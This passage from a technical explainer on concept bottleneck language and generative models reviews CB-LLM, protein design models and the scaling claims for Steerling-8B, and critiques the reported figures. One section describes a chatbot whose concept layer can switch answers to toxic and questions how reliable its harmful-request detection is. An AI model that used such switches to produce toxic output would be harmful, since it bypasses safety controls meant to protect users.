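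BERT alone scored only 62.7% on medical abstracts, and all three bottleneck models scored lower, with CB-LLM at 57.9% and C³M and CT-CBM both at 56.7%. With DeBERTa, a larger model, the losses shrank to between 2.6 and 3.5 points.

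## How can generated text pass through a list of concepts that is never complete?

A classifier gives one answer per text, and a modest number of concepts can cover most of what that answer depends on. A text generator repeatedly chooses the next token, often from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. To continue "The goalkeeper saved the", it needs the grammar of the sentence, the meaning of the last few words and perhaps a name from the previous paragraph.

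Suppose a news generator had four hard concepts, one per topic, with exactly one active at a time and no other route to the output. It could produce only four different sets of next-token probabilities. "Sport" would be active after both "The goalkeeper saved the" and "The match ended in a", so the word "penalty" would be equally likely in both places. In the completeness condition $I(y; x \mid c) = 0$, $y$ is now the next token and $x$ is all the text so far. A complete list would have to name everything in that text that affects the next word, and nobody can write such a list. Developers of concept-based generators have therefore deliberately added a side channel and tried to keep information about the named concepts out of it.

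### One extra vector for everything else

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues developed this approach for images in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (2024). A developer who wants to generate faces may have labels for hair colour, eye colour and skin tone, but these leave out most of a face. The model represents each of the $k$ known concepts with a blended vector $w_i$, as in a concept embedding model, and the unknown concepts with an extra vector, $w_{k+1}$. The rest of the generator produces the image from all $k+1$ vectors. A person can steer the image by setting a concept's probability, which changes the blend.

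Nothing so far stops the extra vector from holding hair colour as well. Ismail and colleagues therefore add an orthogonality loss to the usual task and concept losses. For each image, it is the average overlap between the extra vector and the concept vectors:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|\cos(w_i, w_{k+1})\big|$$

The loss is zero when the extra vector is perpendicular to every concept vector.

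To test steering, the researchers generated images that lacked a concept, switched the concept on, and used a separate classifier to check whether it appeared. With eight concepts for faces, their version of a generative adversarial network succeeded 25.6% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the better of two conventional designs. With 40 concepts, the figures were 23.1% and 2.9%. Steering therefore worked much more often with the bottleneck, although about three in four interventions still failed. Image quality barely changed.

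Removing the orthogonality loss reduced steering success from 25.6% to 19.9%. Removing the extra vector reduced it to 16.5% and also made the images much worse. They scored 44.1 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, while the full bottleneck models scored between 8.2 and 9.3. Without the extra vector, the concept vectors also have to hold everything else about the face, so changing one probably disturbs more than the concept it is named after. That would explain why steering got worse, even though closing a side channel should force the generator to use its concepts.

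The orthogonality loss has a basic weakness, because perpendicular vectors can still hold the same information. If a concept vector is $(1, 0)$ for blond hair and $(2, 0)$ for dark hair, the extra vector could be $(0, 1)$ for blond and $(0, 2)$ for dark. The cosine between the two vectors is zero for every picture, yet the extra vector fully reveals the hair colour.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the extra channel as the part that captures whatever a fixed set of concepts misses. Training such a generator from scratch takes a lot of compute and requires images with concept labels. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) propose two less compute-intensive methods for image generators.

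### Steering proteins

Proteins are a convenient step between images and prose because they are sequences of amino acids, which a language model can treat as tokens, and software can calculate many of their properties exactly. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that fills in hidden positions in a sequence. The model uses a summary of the whole protein to estimate 718 concepts, such as its electric charge or the species it comes from. A separate network produces an "unknown" vector for each position, and an orthogonality loss discourages overlap between that vector and the concepts. One linear layer uses the concepts and the unknown vector to score the possible amino acids.

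The researchers compared this model with two conditional models, which receive the concepts as extra input and can learn to ignore them. For each of 14 calculable properties, they took proteins with very low or very high values, hid 5% of each sequence, set the concept to the opposite extreme and had each model fill the gaps. Chance would move the property in the right direction about 50% of the time. The bottleneck model did so almost every time, beating the conditional models by more than 15 percentage points, and its average change was about three times as large as theirs. It also moved charge and hydropathy (how strongly a protein repels water) together in the right directions in 94% of cases.

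Some of the bottleneck model's advantage over the simpler of the two conditional models comes from the choice of positions to hide. The bottleneck model hid the amino acids that most opposed the desired change, while the simpler model hid them at random. In a separate test on the bottleneck model, choosing positions this way doubled the effect. The comparison with the other conditional model is fairer because that model also chose its positions.

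The way the linear layer was trained probably also leads it to use the concepts. It learned from the true concept values, as in the independent training of Koh and colleagues. Software calculates those values from the whole protein, including the hidden positions, so they contain information about the missing amino acids that the visible ones may not. Independent training does not stop leakage through the unknown vectors, though. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that some concept information can remain there and that better separation methods are needed.

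Perplexity measures the bottleneck's effect on prediction by showing how uncertain a model is about the correct token. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to choosing among three equally likely options, so lower is better. On 10,000 antibody sequences, the bottleneck model with 150 million parameters scored 3.20. That was about 8% higher than the 2.97 scored by its closest ordinary counterpart, LBSTER, a protein model of the same size whose efficient training recipe the group followed. The conditional models scored 2.62 and 2.74, with the help of true property values as input. ESM2, another ordinary model, scored 4.84. At 24 million parameters, the bottleneck model scored 4.29 and LBSTER scored 8.20, so the results don't show a consistent loss from adding the bottleneck. Larger versions of the bottleneck model predicted better but were no easier to control.

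### Two layers and an adversary

Sun and colleagues built the text-generating version of CB-LLM from Llama 3 8B. At each step, the language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$. Two layers read this vector in parallel. The concept layer outputs one value $c_j$ per concept, with negative values set to zero, and the unsupervised layer outputs unnamed values $u_m$. A final linear layer combines them into a logit for each token $v$ in the vocabulary (leaving out a constant):

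$$\text{logit}_v = \sum_j W_{vj}\, c_j + \sum_m V_{vm}\, u_m$$

The second sum is the side channel. To keep concept information out of it, Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier, the adversary, to guess the concept from the unsupervised values. At the same time they train the unsupervised layer to make the adversary's guesses useless. All the parts train together on the sum of five losses:

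$$L = L_c + L_t + L_d + L_e + \lambda R(W)$$

- $L_c$ is the concept loss, which trains the concept layer to match the concept labels.
- $L_t$ is the token loss, the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly.
- $L_d$ is the detection loss, which trains the adversary to guess the concept correctly.
- $L_e = \sum_k p_k \log p_k$, averaged over the texts, trains the unsupervised layer. Here $p_k$ is the probability the adversary gives to concept $k$, and the sum is lowest when all the probabilities are equal.
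- $R(W)$ is the classifier's penalty on weights, applied here to those from concepts to tokens, so that each concept affects a small set of words.

After training, the developers discard the adversary and keep the two parallel layers.

They fine-tuned the generator on the four datasets they had used for classification, with at most 100,000 texts from each. The concepts were the datasets' own class labels, so there were two for each set of reviews, four for the news and 14 for the encyclopaedia entries. In the steering test, the generator started without a prompt and wrote passages of 100 tokens, while the researchers held the chosen concept at 100 and the others at 0. A separate RoBERTa classifier then classified each passage, and the steerability score is the share it assigned to the chosen class.

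| Llama 3 8B | SST2 | Yelp | AGNews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy, with adversary | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Concept accuracy, without adversary | 96.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Steerability, with adversary | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Steerability, without adversary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Perplexity, with adversary | 116.22 | 13.03 | 18.25 | 37.59 |
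| Perplexity, without adversary | 59.19 | 12.39 | 17.93 | 35.13 |
| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.70 | 6.62 | 12.52 | 41.50 |

### Correct concepts that do nothing

On DBpedia, the adversary raised steerability from 0.21 to 0.76, while concept accuracy stayed within 0.1 points. Without the adversary, the model recognised a text's topic almost perfectly, but setting the topic by hand usually failed to change what it wrote. This is strong evidence that concept information leaked through the side channel, because the adversary is designed to remove that information from the channel, and adding it restored much of the control.

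Sun and colleagues describe steerability without the adversary as close to that of random generation. That fits SST2, where chance is about 0.50 because there are two classes. Steerability was above chance on AGNews, where chance is 0.25, and on DBpedia, where it is about 0.07, so the concepts kept some influence on those datasets even without the adversary.

The logit formula shows how a concept can be correct but have little or no effect on the generated text. The concept loss rewards the model for giving "sport" a high value on sports stories, but it does not require the weight from "sport" to the word "goal" to be large. If that weight is zero, "sport" has no effect on the logit for "goal". If it is 0.02, raising "sport" from 0 to 100 adds only 2 to that logit, and the model will keep writing about business if the side channel adds 6 to the logit for "profit".

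Training even favours this outcome. Both layers read the same vector $h$, so the side channel can supply any information that the concept values give the final layer. The penalty $R(W)$ applies only to the weights on the concepts, so the same information can pass through the side channel without that penalty. The concepts were useful to the protein model because their true values contained information from the hidden positions. In the text generator, the adversary has to make the concepts useful by removing the topic from the side channel.

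A high concept accuracy therefore says little about control. Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *When Covariance Is Not Enough*, use a more direct check in a model that generates the gene activity of single cells. They keep the unknown part $u$ fixed, change one concept from a source value to a target value, and measure how far the output moves:

$$\text{edit ratio} = \frac{\lVert \text{dec}(c^{\text{target}}, u) - \text{dec}(c^{\text{source}}, u)\rVert}{\lVert \text{dec}(c^{\text{source}}, u)\rVert}$$

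"dec" is the part of the network that turns the concepts and the unknown values into an output. A ratio near zero means that the concept has almost no effect on this output, even if the model detects the concept accurately. With a weak penalty on the side channel, the ratio for one tissue concept was 0.04 on real data. The same ratio could be computed for a text generator from its next-token logits.

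Steerability is a limited measure of the same thing. Holding a concept at 100 shows that a very high value can influence the text, but not how much the concept contributes when the model runs normally. The test also starts without a prompt, so no earlier words favour another topic. Once the concept has produced a few words about football, the side channel can use them to continue on that topic. A prompt about share prices would make the test harder, because the earlier words would favour a different topic.

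### What happens to the text

The table also shows that the concept model's text quality was worse on three datasets. Its perplexity was 13.03 on Yelp, nearly double the 6.62 of ordinary fine-tuning. It was 46% higher on AGNews and 37% higher on SST2, where it rose from 84.70 to 116.22. On DBpedia the concept model did better, with a perplexity of 37.59 against 41.50.

Sun and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that these small differences do not affect quality. First, they measured perplexity by having the original Llama 3 8B score passages that the fine-tuned models had written, whereas the standard test has a model predict existing text. Second, passages that lack fluency can quickly reach a perplexity of around 500 on their measure.

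The first reason is fair, since dull or repetitive text can get a low perplexity, so the scores do not rank quality reliably. The second reason shows only that the passages are not gibberish. One model can write fluently and still write worse than another, and a near doubling is not a small difference. Human ratings of the passages would be more informative, but Sun and colleagues collected human ratings only for the classifier.

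The last three rows of the table help show where the increase in perplexity comes from. Even without the adversary, perplexity on Yelp and AGNews was much higher than in the ordinary model, and adding the adversary raised it by less than one point. Most of the increase on those two datasets must therefore come from other parts of the design. On SST2, adding the adversary nearly doubled perplexity, from 59.19 to 116.22.

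The DBpedia advantage seems to depend on the language model. With Llama 2 13B, the concept model had higher perplexity than ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets, including 45.72 against 29.04 on DBpedia. With Mistral 7B, it had lower perplexity on DBpedia and higher perplexity on the other three. Steerability also varied, and on AGNews it ranged from 0.62 with Mistral to 0.90 with Llama 2.

### What a linear adversary can miss

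A linear classifier computes only a weighted sum of the unsupervised values. Suppose the side channel has two units, each either $+1$ or $-1$. In sports stories they always match and in business stories they always differ, with both signs equally common. No weighted sum of the two separates the topics, so the adversary gives each topic a probability of one half and the loss $L_e$ is as low as it can be, even though the side channel still contains the topic.

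The final layer can use such a hidden trace even though it is linear too, because it scores many tokens at once. For example, it can give "goal" the logit $u_1 + u_2$, "match" $-u_1 - u_2$, "profit" $u_1 - u_2$ and "shares" $u_2 - u_1$, all multiplied by a large number. The most likely word is then about sport when the units are equal and about business when they differ. Concept information that the adversary cannot find can therefore still determine what the model writes and work against an intervention.

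Traeuble and colleagues faced a similar problem with cells. Their named concepts were cell type and tissue, and the unknown part had to hold what was specific to each donor. To test an edit, they switched the tissue and compared the result with real cells from the same donor. Their score is the distance from the result to those real cells, divided by the distance from the average population in the new tissue to the same cells. A score below 1 means the edit came closer to the donor's cells than the average did.

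In simulated data, a penalty on linear correlation worked when tissue shifted every donor's gene activity by the same amount (scores of 0.06 to 0.09). It failed at every strength when tissue instead amplified each donor's own pattern (1.09 to 1.30). Adding a penalty that also detects nonlinear dependence reduced the score to 0.15, but at ten times the weight the score rose to 2.16 because the edited cells no longer resembled real ones. These figures come from single training runs, and a correlation penalty is not the same as a trained adversary. But both detect only linear traces, and the simulation shows that nonlinear traces can spoil an edit.

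For the text generator, a researcher could freeze the trained model and fit a new nonlinear classifier to the unsupervised values. The classifier would almost certainly detect some information about the topic. A side channel that helps to continue "The goalkeeper saved the" has to hold some trace of the goalkeeper, and that trace reveals the topic. Removing every sign of the topic would make the next word harder to predict. The adversary had little effect on perplexity for three of the datasets, which is good for the text, but an adversary that removed only the most easily detected traces would be expected to have little effect too.

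The short concept lists also limit the result. With two to 14 classes, a football story may be labelled "sport", but the experiment does not test whether people can steer its tone, its accuracy or the team it favours. Sun and colleagues note that their automatic scoring method could label more concepts. The adversary would then have to remove many overlapping properties from the side channel, which is probably harder than removing the topic alone.

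### A chatbot with a switch for harmful answers

Sun and colleagues also applied the design to a chatbot. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on two collections of conversations, ToxicDPOqa and toxic-chat, and gave it four concepts. Two indicate whether the user's request is harmless or harmful, and the other two control whether the answer will be harmless or toxic. A person who sees the "harmful request" concept activate can then raise the "harmless answer" concept.

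The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its steerability score was 0.9137, so about one answer in twelve did not follow the setting. The score does not distinguish toxic answers under the "harmless" setting, which are safety failures, from harmless answers under the "toxic" setting, which are only failures of control.

The detection figure is hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues do not explain how they built the test set. If most of the harmful requests come from one collection and most of the harmless ones from the other, a detector could score almost perfectly by recognising each collection's style. Their published example shows the detector responding to a request with words such as "kill" and "people". A useful extra test would include harmless requests with violent words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and harmful requests in polite language.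 Until someone runs such a test, the result mainly shows that the concept layer can separate these particular requests. The steerability score is better evidence for the design because it shows that the answer concepts usually affect what the chatbot writes. The same control lets anyone with access to the concept layer ask for toxic answers.

### Backpack models

In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) avoid the incomplete list by not naming the components in advance. Their model learns several sense vectors for each word in its vocabulary. To predict the next word, it adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far, weighted according to context, and turns the sum into logits. A sense vector stays the same wherever its word appears, so it always raises the logits of the same next words, by an amount that depends on its weight.

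Every prediction passes through the sense vectors, so the design needs no separate channel for what they leave out. But the vectors come without labels, so a person has to look at which words each one makes more likely and decide what to call it, and some may have no good name. An ordinary neural network computes the weights on the vectors, so a reader can see that a particular sense mattered in a sentence, but not why its weight was so large.

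## Does the cost grow or shrink as language models get larger?

Sun and colleagues built their text generator by adding at most 14 concepts to an already trained language model. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI, trained Steerling-8B from scratch with about 33,000 concepts. The model has roughly 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company claims that a concept layer adds a small cost that stays fixed as the model grows. If the cost grew with the model, it would rule out the design for the largest models.

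Guide Labs made all the measurements itself, on its own models. Where it trained comparable models with and without concepts, the penalty seems to have shrunk as training compute rose. But that comparison covers a narrow range of fairly small models, and the finished design does not force information through the named concepts.

### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

Steerling-8B needed concept labels for its whole training corpus, far more text than people could annotate. Guide Labs built a pipeline called Atlas to produce them:

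1. It took 6.6 million documents (web pages, academic papers, mathematics, code, and questions with answers) and split them into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens. Mistral-Small-3.1, an openly available language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 free-form tags for each chunk. This gave about 14 million different tags.
2. A sentence-embedding model turned the tags into vectors, and a clustering program sorted them into 80,000 groups, so that "missing dog" and "missing pet incident" would end up together. Mistral rated how well each group hung together, and Guide Labs dropped about 17,000 of them. Mistral then named the rest. After merging near-duplicates and adding short lists of tones and other attributes, the company had 33,732 concepts.
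3. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, learned to assign the concepts from 2.3 million labelled chunks. It then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the corpus, about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The last step is the weakest. Mistral also rated the labels, on a scale where 2 means that a concept is only tangentially related to the chunk and 3 means that it is moderately present. Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, but the small model's labels on new chunks, the kind Steerling-8B learned from, averaged 2.94. Human raters scored small matched samples of the earlier labels about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did.

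Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept and rated whether they formed a recognisable idea. The annotators said the words did in 55% of responses and called them incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, raters gave the Atlas names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

Labelling also takes compute, which the scaling study does not count. Running the 0.6-billion-parameter model over the corpus took about 2% as much compute as training Steerling-8B, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token.

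### Three parts that add up to the original

At each position in a text, a language model computes a vector $h$, called the hidden state. Normally a single linear layer turns it into logits for the possible tokens. Steerling-8B has a concept module just before that layer, which rebuilds the hidden state as a sum:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The known part, $\hat{k}$, comes from the $n = 33{,}732$ Atlas concepts:

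$$\hat{k} = k_1 K_1 + k_2 K_2 + \dots + k_n K_n$$

Here $k_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how active concept $i$ is, and $K_i$ is a vector the model learned for that concept. The unknown part, $\hat{u}$, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unlabeled concepts. The residual, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, is what remains.

Because the final layer is linear, the logit of any token $y$ splits exactly into three contributions, where $W_y$ holds the layer's weights for that token:

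$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

Suppose the logit for "goal" is 7. The known concepts might contribute 4 of that, the unknown concepts 2 and the residual 1. The known part also splits by concept, so a reader could see that "football" contributed 3 of the 4.

Putting the definition of $\varepsilon$ into the first equation gives $\bar{h} = h$. The finished model therefore passes the same hidden state to its final layer as it would without the module. The residual and the unknown concepts are side channels that together can hold anything the known concepts leave out. Any ordinary language model could be rewritten in this form without losing accuracy, although the contributions of its known concepts might then be meaningless or tiny.

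This design should therefore have a small cost, because the cost can come only from the compute the module uses and from the training pressures meant to make the prediction depend on the concepts.

### How Steerling-8B is trained

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in tokens hidden at random. It is "causal" because it processes text in blocks of 64 tokens, and its predictions can use tokens in the current block and earlier blocks, but not later ones. Within a block, it can use tokens on both sides of a blank. It generates each block by starting with 64 blanks and repeatedly filling in the one it predicts with the most confidence. Guide Labs chose this kind of model partly because a concept usually spans several tokens.

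Training minimises the sum of four losses. The token loss works as in Sun and colleagues' generator, but on the hidden tokens. The concept loss compares the known concepts with the Atlas labels, which give the concepts in a chunk but not the tokens that express them. The model therefore combines its token-level values $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ into the probability that the concept occurs at least once among the chunk's hidden tokens:

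$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

Guide Labs calls this OR-aggregation. Three tokens with values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give about 0.92, so one clear detection is enough. But 100 tokens with a value of 0.03 each also give about 0.95, so a model can nearly satisfy the loss without tying the concept to particular words.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the labelled concepts. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, so it can miss nonlinear traces, as Sun and colleagues' adversary could. During the main training run, these two losses adjusted only the part of the network that computes the unknown concepts. Only the token and concept losses could change the transformer, the large network that produces $h$. This probably helps to keep the cost low, because a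 good language model already needs to represent what a passage is about.

Two further measures push the model to use its concepts. Residual dropout removes $\varepsilon$ at random during training, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so the model cannot always rely on it. Teacher forcing replaces the predicted known part with one computed from the Atlas labels, at every step early in training, then about half the time, and not at all by the end. Like the independent training of Koh and colleagues, teacher forcing limits how much extra information the token loss can push into the concept values.

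### Four families of models

To measure the cost, Guide Labs trained autoregressive and diffusion models of many sizes, each with and without the concept module. It set four compute budgets per family, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Within a budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, and some intermediate size gives the lowest loss. The researchers estimated this lowest loss, $L^*$, and the size that achieves it, $P^*$, for each budget $C$. They then fitted a power law to each:

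$$L^*(C) = a_L\, C^{\alpha_L}, \qquad P^*(C) = a_P\, C^{\alpha_P}$$

| Family | Loss exponent $\alpha_L$ | 90% interval | Size exponent $\alpha_P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.062 to −0.058 | 0.528 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | −0.072 to −0.067 | 0.621 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.057 to −0.049 | 0.632 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | −0.075 to −0.069 | 0.686 |

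*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes these differences as a small, fixed offset in the exponents. That is easily mistaken for a fixed gap in loss. Dividing one power law by the other gives

$$\frac{L^*_{\text{concepts}}}{L^*_{\text{plain}}} = \frac{a_{\text{concepts}}}{a_{\text{plain}}}\; C^{\,\alpha_{\text{concepts}} - \alpha_{\text{plain}}}$$

where both exponents are loss exponents. The ratio stays constant only if they are equal. If the concept models had an exponent closer to zero, their relative penalty would grow without limit, however small the offset. In both pairs it is further from zero, so the loss of the concept models falls faster and the penalty shrinks. Between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOPs, the ratio falls by about 2% for the autoregressive pair and 4% for the diffusion pair. At a loss of 3, that is about 0.07 and 0.13 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss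 when the logarithm is natural, and perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss.)

With ten times the compute, the best plain autoregressive model becomes 3.4 times as large and the best one with concepts 4.2 times as large. The size exponents behind these figures don't measure how well the models predict, so they don't measure cost directly. They are also unstable. For the diffusion models with concepts, the exponent rose from 0.574 before the final phase of training to 0.686 after it, a bigger change than adding concepts made.

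The developer's web summary of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says that the two kinds of model have "the same slope and a small constant gap". But the exponents do not support equal slopes, since their intervals do not overlap within each pair. The description better fits an earlier study, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which compared three model sizes and found nearly parallel lines. Neither study found a penalty that grows with model size.

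The larger problem is the comparison's narrow range. The budgets Guide Labs lists run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, a factor of about 50, although it describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute. The plain models stop at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and the concept models start at $10^{19}$, so the two overlap across roughly one order of magnitude. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, 760 times the largest budget for a plain model.

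### A fixed list in a growing model

Guide Labs attributes the steeper slopes to the fact that every model in the study used the same list of concepts, whatever its size, and that in the smallest models the concept module was larger than the rest of the model. The shares of compute below follow from the company's formula for operations per token.

| Size without the module | Module's share of parameters | Module's share of training compute |
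|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 66% |
| 200 million | 38% | 24% |
| 800 million | 18% | 13% |
| 3 billion | 7% | 6% |
| 8 billion | about 4% | about 3% |

At a given compute budget, a small model with concepts has much less compute left for its transformer, which raises its loss. This effect shrinks as models grow, which makes the fitted slope steeper. It is nearly gone at 8 billion parameters, so the slope should flatten beyond that size. Guide Labs agrees that its exponents are probably steeper than the long-run rate.

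The module's compute may not be the whole explanation. Based on the fitted slopes, giving a plain model 24% less compute would raise its loss by less than 2%. That is less than the change in the diffusion pair, unless the best models at the lowest compute budgets were very small. Concept models also learn from the Atlas labels, which come from a 24-billion-parameter language model and are not used to train the plain models. Extra labels can help, as they did for the small, older network that Tan and colleagues trained. The measured penalty could therefore be the increase in loss from the module minus a reduction from the labels.

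The module's share of parameters also shrinks as models get larger, because the list of named concepts stays the same length. Guide Labs expects it to drop below 1% in the largest models. But a more capable model presumably draws on more distinctions, and with a fixed list, the extra ones have to go into the unknown concepts or the residual. If developers lengthened the list, the module's share would fall more slowly. The study keeps the list at 33,732 concepts throughout, so it doesn't measure the effect of lengthening the list as models grow.

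### Predicting the loss of the 8B model

Guide Labs also used its small models to predict the loss of Steerling-8B. A simple power law puts it at 2.25 nats, and the real value was 2.72. A second formula did better:

$$L(P, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $L_\infty$ is a loss that no amount of compute can get below. The formula predicts a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, which is 0.11 nats lower than its actual loss. The model's perplexity was therefore about 12% higher than predicted.

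An error of 0.11 nats is reasonable for a jump of nearly 250 times in compute, especially as Steerling-8B was trained on a different mix of data from the small models. This suggests that a developer can use small concept models to plan a large one. But it does not show how much the concepts raise the loss, because Guide Labs has not reported results for a plain 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. The formula is too imprecise to replace that missing model, since its error is about as large as the whole change in the diffusion penalty between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOPs.

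Because the simple power law fails, nobody can use its exponents to estimate the penalty at 8 billion parameters. The fitted floors are no more reliable, because the data cover such a narrow range of budgets. For diffusion models, the floor is 2.66 without concepts and 1.94 with them, which would mean that adding concepts eventually improves a model by 0.7 nats. But the 90% intervals overlap, and the one for the concept models runs from 0.14 to 2.47.

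Another weakness of the diffusion losses is that they are estimates of an upper bound. Guide Labs computed them in four ways, and the loss exponent of the plain models ranged from −0.039 to −0.071. That spread is larger than the difference that adding concepts makes. The company used the same estimator for both models in the pair, which keeps the comparison fair, but how fast the penalty shrinks may depend on which estimator it used.

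### Benchmarks against other models

Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with openly available models of similar size. The averages for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, cover seven tests of common sense, knowledge and mathematics. The averages after instruction training cover six tests, some of them different. Most of the other models' scores come from their own developers' reports.

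| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The company claims that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average of these models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That is roughly true for the base models, where the six rivals average 57.8 and Steerling-8B is 11% below that. Individual rivals range from 3 points behind Steerling-8B to 16 points ahead. After instruction training, the five listed rivals average 45.4, and Steerling-8B is 26% below that.

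Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends on one test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Steerling-8B scored 44.4%, LLaMA2 13.1% and DeepSeek 17.4%. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, LLaMA2 54.0 and DeepSeek 54.6. Steerling-8B's GSM8K score has more to do with data than with architecture. It was 14.0% after the main training run and rose to 44.4% during mid-training, a second stage of 150 billion tokens that included much more mathematics.

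Other choices also changed the scores a lot while the concept module stayed in place. In the main run, Guide Labs gradually raised the share of hidden tokens from about 20% to 80%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the middle of the run and then fell by about a quarter. Guide Labs later trained the finished checkpoint on another 10 billion tokens in two ways. With a uniform mix of light and heavy masking, MMLU rose from 29.8% to 41.6%. With heavy masking, it fell from 29.8% to 28.0%. A poor masking schedule, which is unrelated to concepts, can therefore lower a test score by more than 10 points.

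LLaDA 8B is the most informative comparison because, like Steerling-8B, it is a diffusion model. It scores 10 points higher on the base tests, with about twice the compute. The two models are almost level on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage, and Steerling-8B is ahead on two other tests. Nearly all of Steerling-8B's deficit comes from MMLU, mathematics and a test of resolving pronouns. This pattern suggests a shortage of suitable training data more than a general loss of ability, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

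Because the models share an architecture, diffusion alone cannot explain the 10-point difference. It is harder to say how much diffusion lowers performance compared with autoregressive training. Guide Labs' loss figures can't be used to measure this, because the loss is exact for autoregressive models but an estimated bound for diffusion models.

The earlier study by Ismail and colleagues comes closest to a controlled benchmark test. They trained small, medium and large models with and without a concept module, using the same data and the same transformer. Average accuracy on five tests was almost the same for both kinds throughout training, especially in the larger models. For Steerling-8B, a comparison with an otherwise identical model that has no concept module would answer the question directly. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so this control would be expensive,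 but fairly ordinary for a company that trains models of this size.

### What happens without the residual

All of these results are for models that can send anything through the residual. Guide Labs also trained a model without the residual, using a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, so the hidden state was only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$. The loss was clearly higher from the start and stayed higher. HellaSwag accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its gain over chance.

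Guide Labs kept the residual, partly because it did not know how the cost of removing it would compound at larger scale. Its claim that the cost of interpretability does not grow applies to a design with the residual, and the company was not willing to assume the same for a design without it. Even the model without the residual could use 101,196 unknown concepts. A model restricted to the known concepts would presumably do much worse.

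The module that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 had no residual either, yet they found almost no loss of accuracy. Compression in the later models might explain the difference. To save memory, Guide Labs compressed the vectors of the unknown concepts so that $\hat{u}$ can vary in only 256 independent directions, while the hidden state of the 1.5-billion model has 2,304. Without a residual, the known concepts would have to supply everything else. The compression was harmless as long as the model had the residual. Guide Labs changed one setting at a time, so its experiments do not show whether a model with uncompressed vectors could do without the residual.

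One result hints that larger models need the residual less. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the release of the model's weights, reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. Residual dropout had prepared the model for this removal, so the test was gentler than training without a residual from the start. Multiple-choice tests may also miss damage that would show up in written text, because the model only has to rank the right answer above a few others. To find out whether a strict bottleneck hurts performance more or less as models grow, Guide Labs would have to repeat its 1.5-billion-parameter experiment at several sizes.

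## Do a large model's concepts carry its predictions, and can people steer by them?

For every token Steerling-8B writes, a reader can see how much each named concept added to the token's logit. But the concept module does not limit what else reaches the output, because its known part $\hat{k}$, unknown part $\hat{u}$ and residual $\varepsilon$ add up to the original hidden state $h$ whatever values the concepts have. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the module as forcing every prediction through concepts that people can interpret, but the algebra does not support that description. Only training can make the model depend on its concepts, through the extra losses and residual dropout.

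The finished model works the same way. Residual dropout applies only during training, so the residual is normally present when the model writes text. From mid-training onward, the module uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each token. Whatever the other concepts would have contributed goes into the residual.

### Room for more than the names

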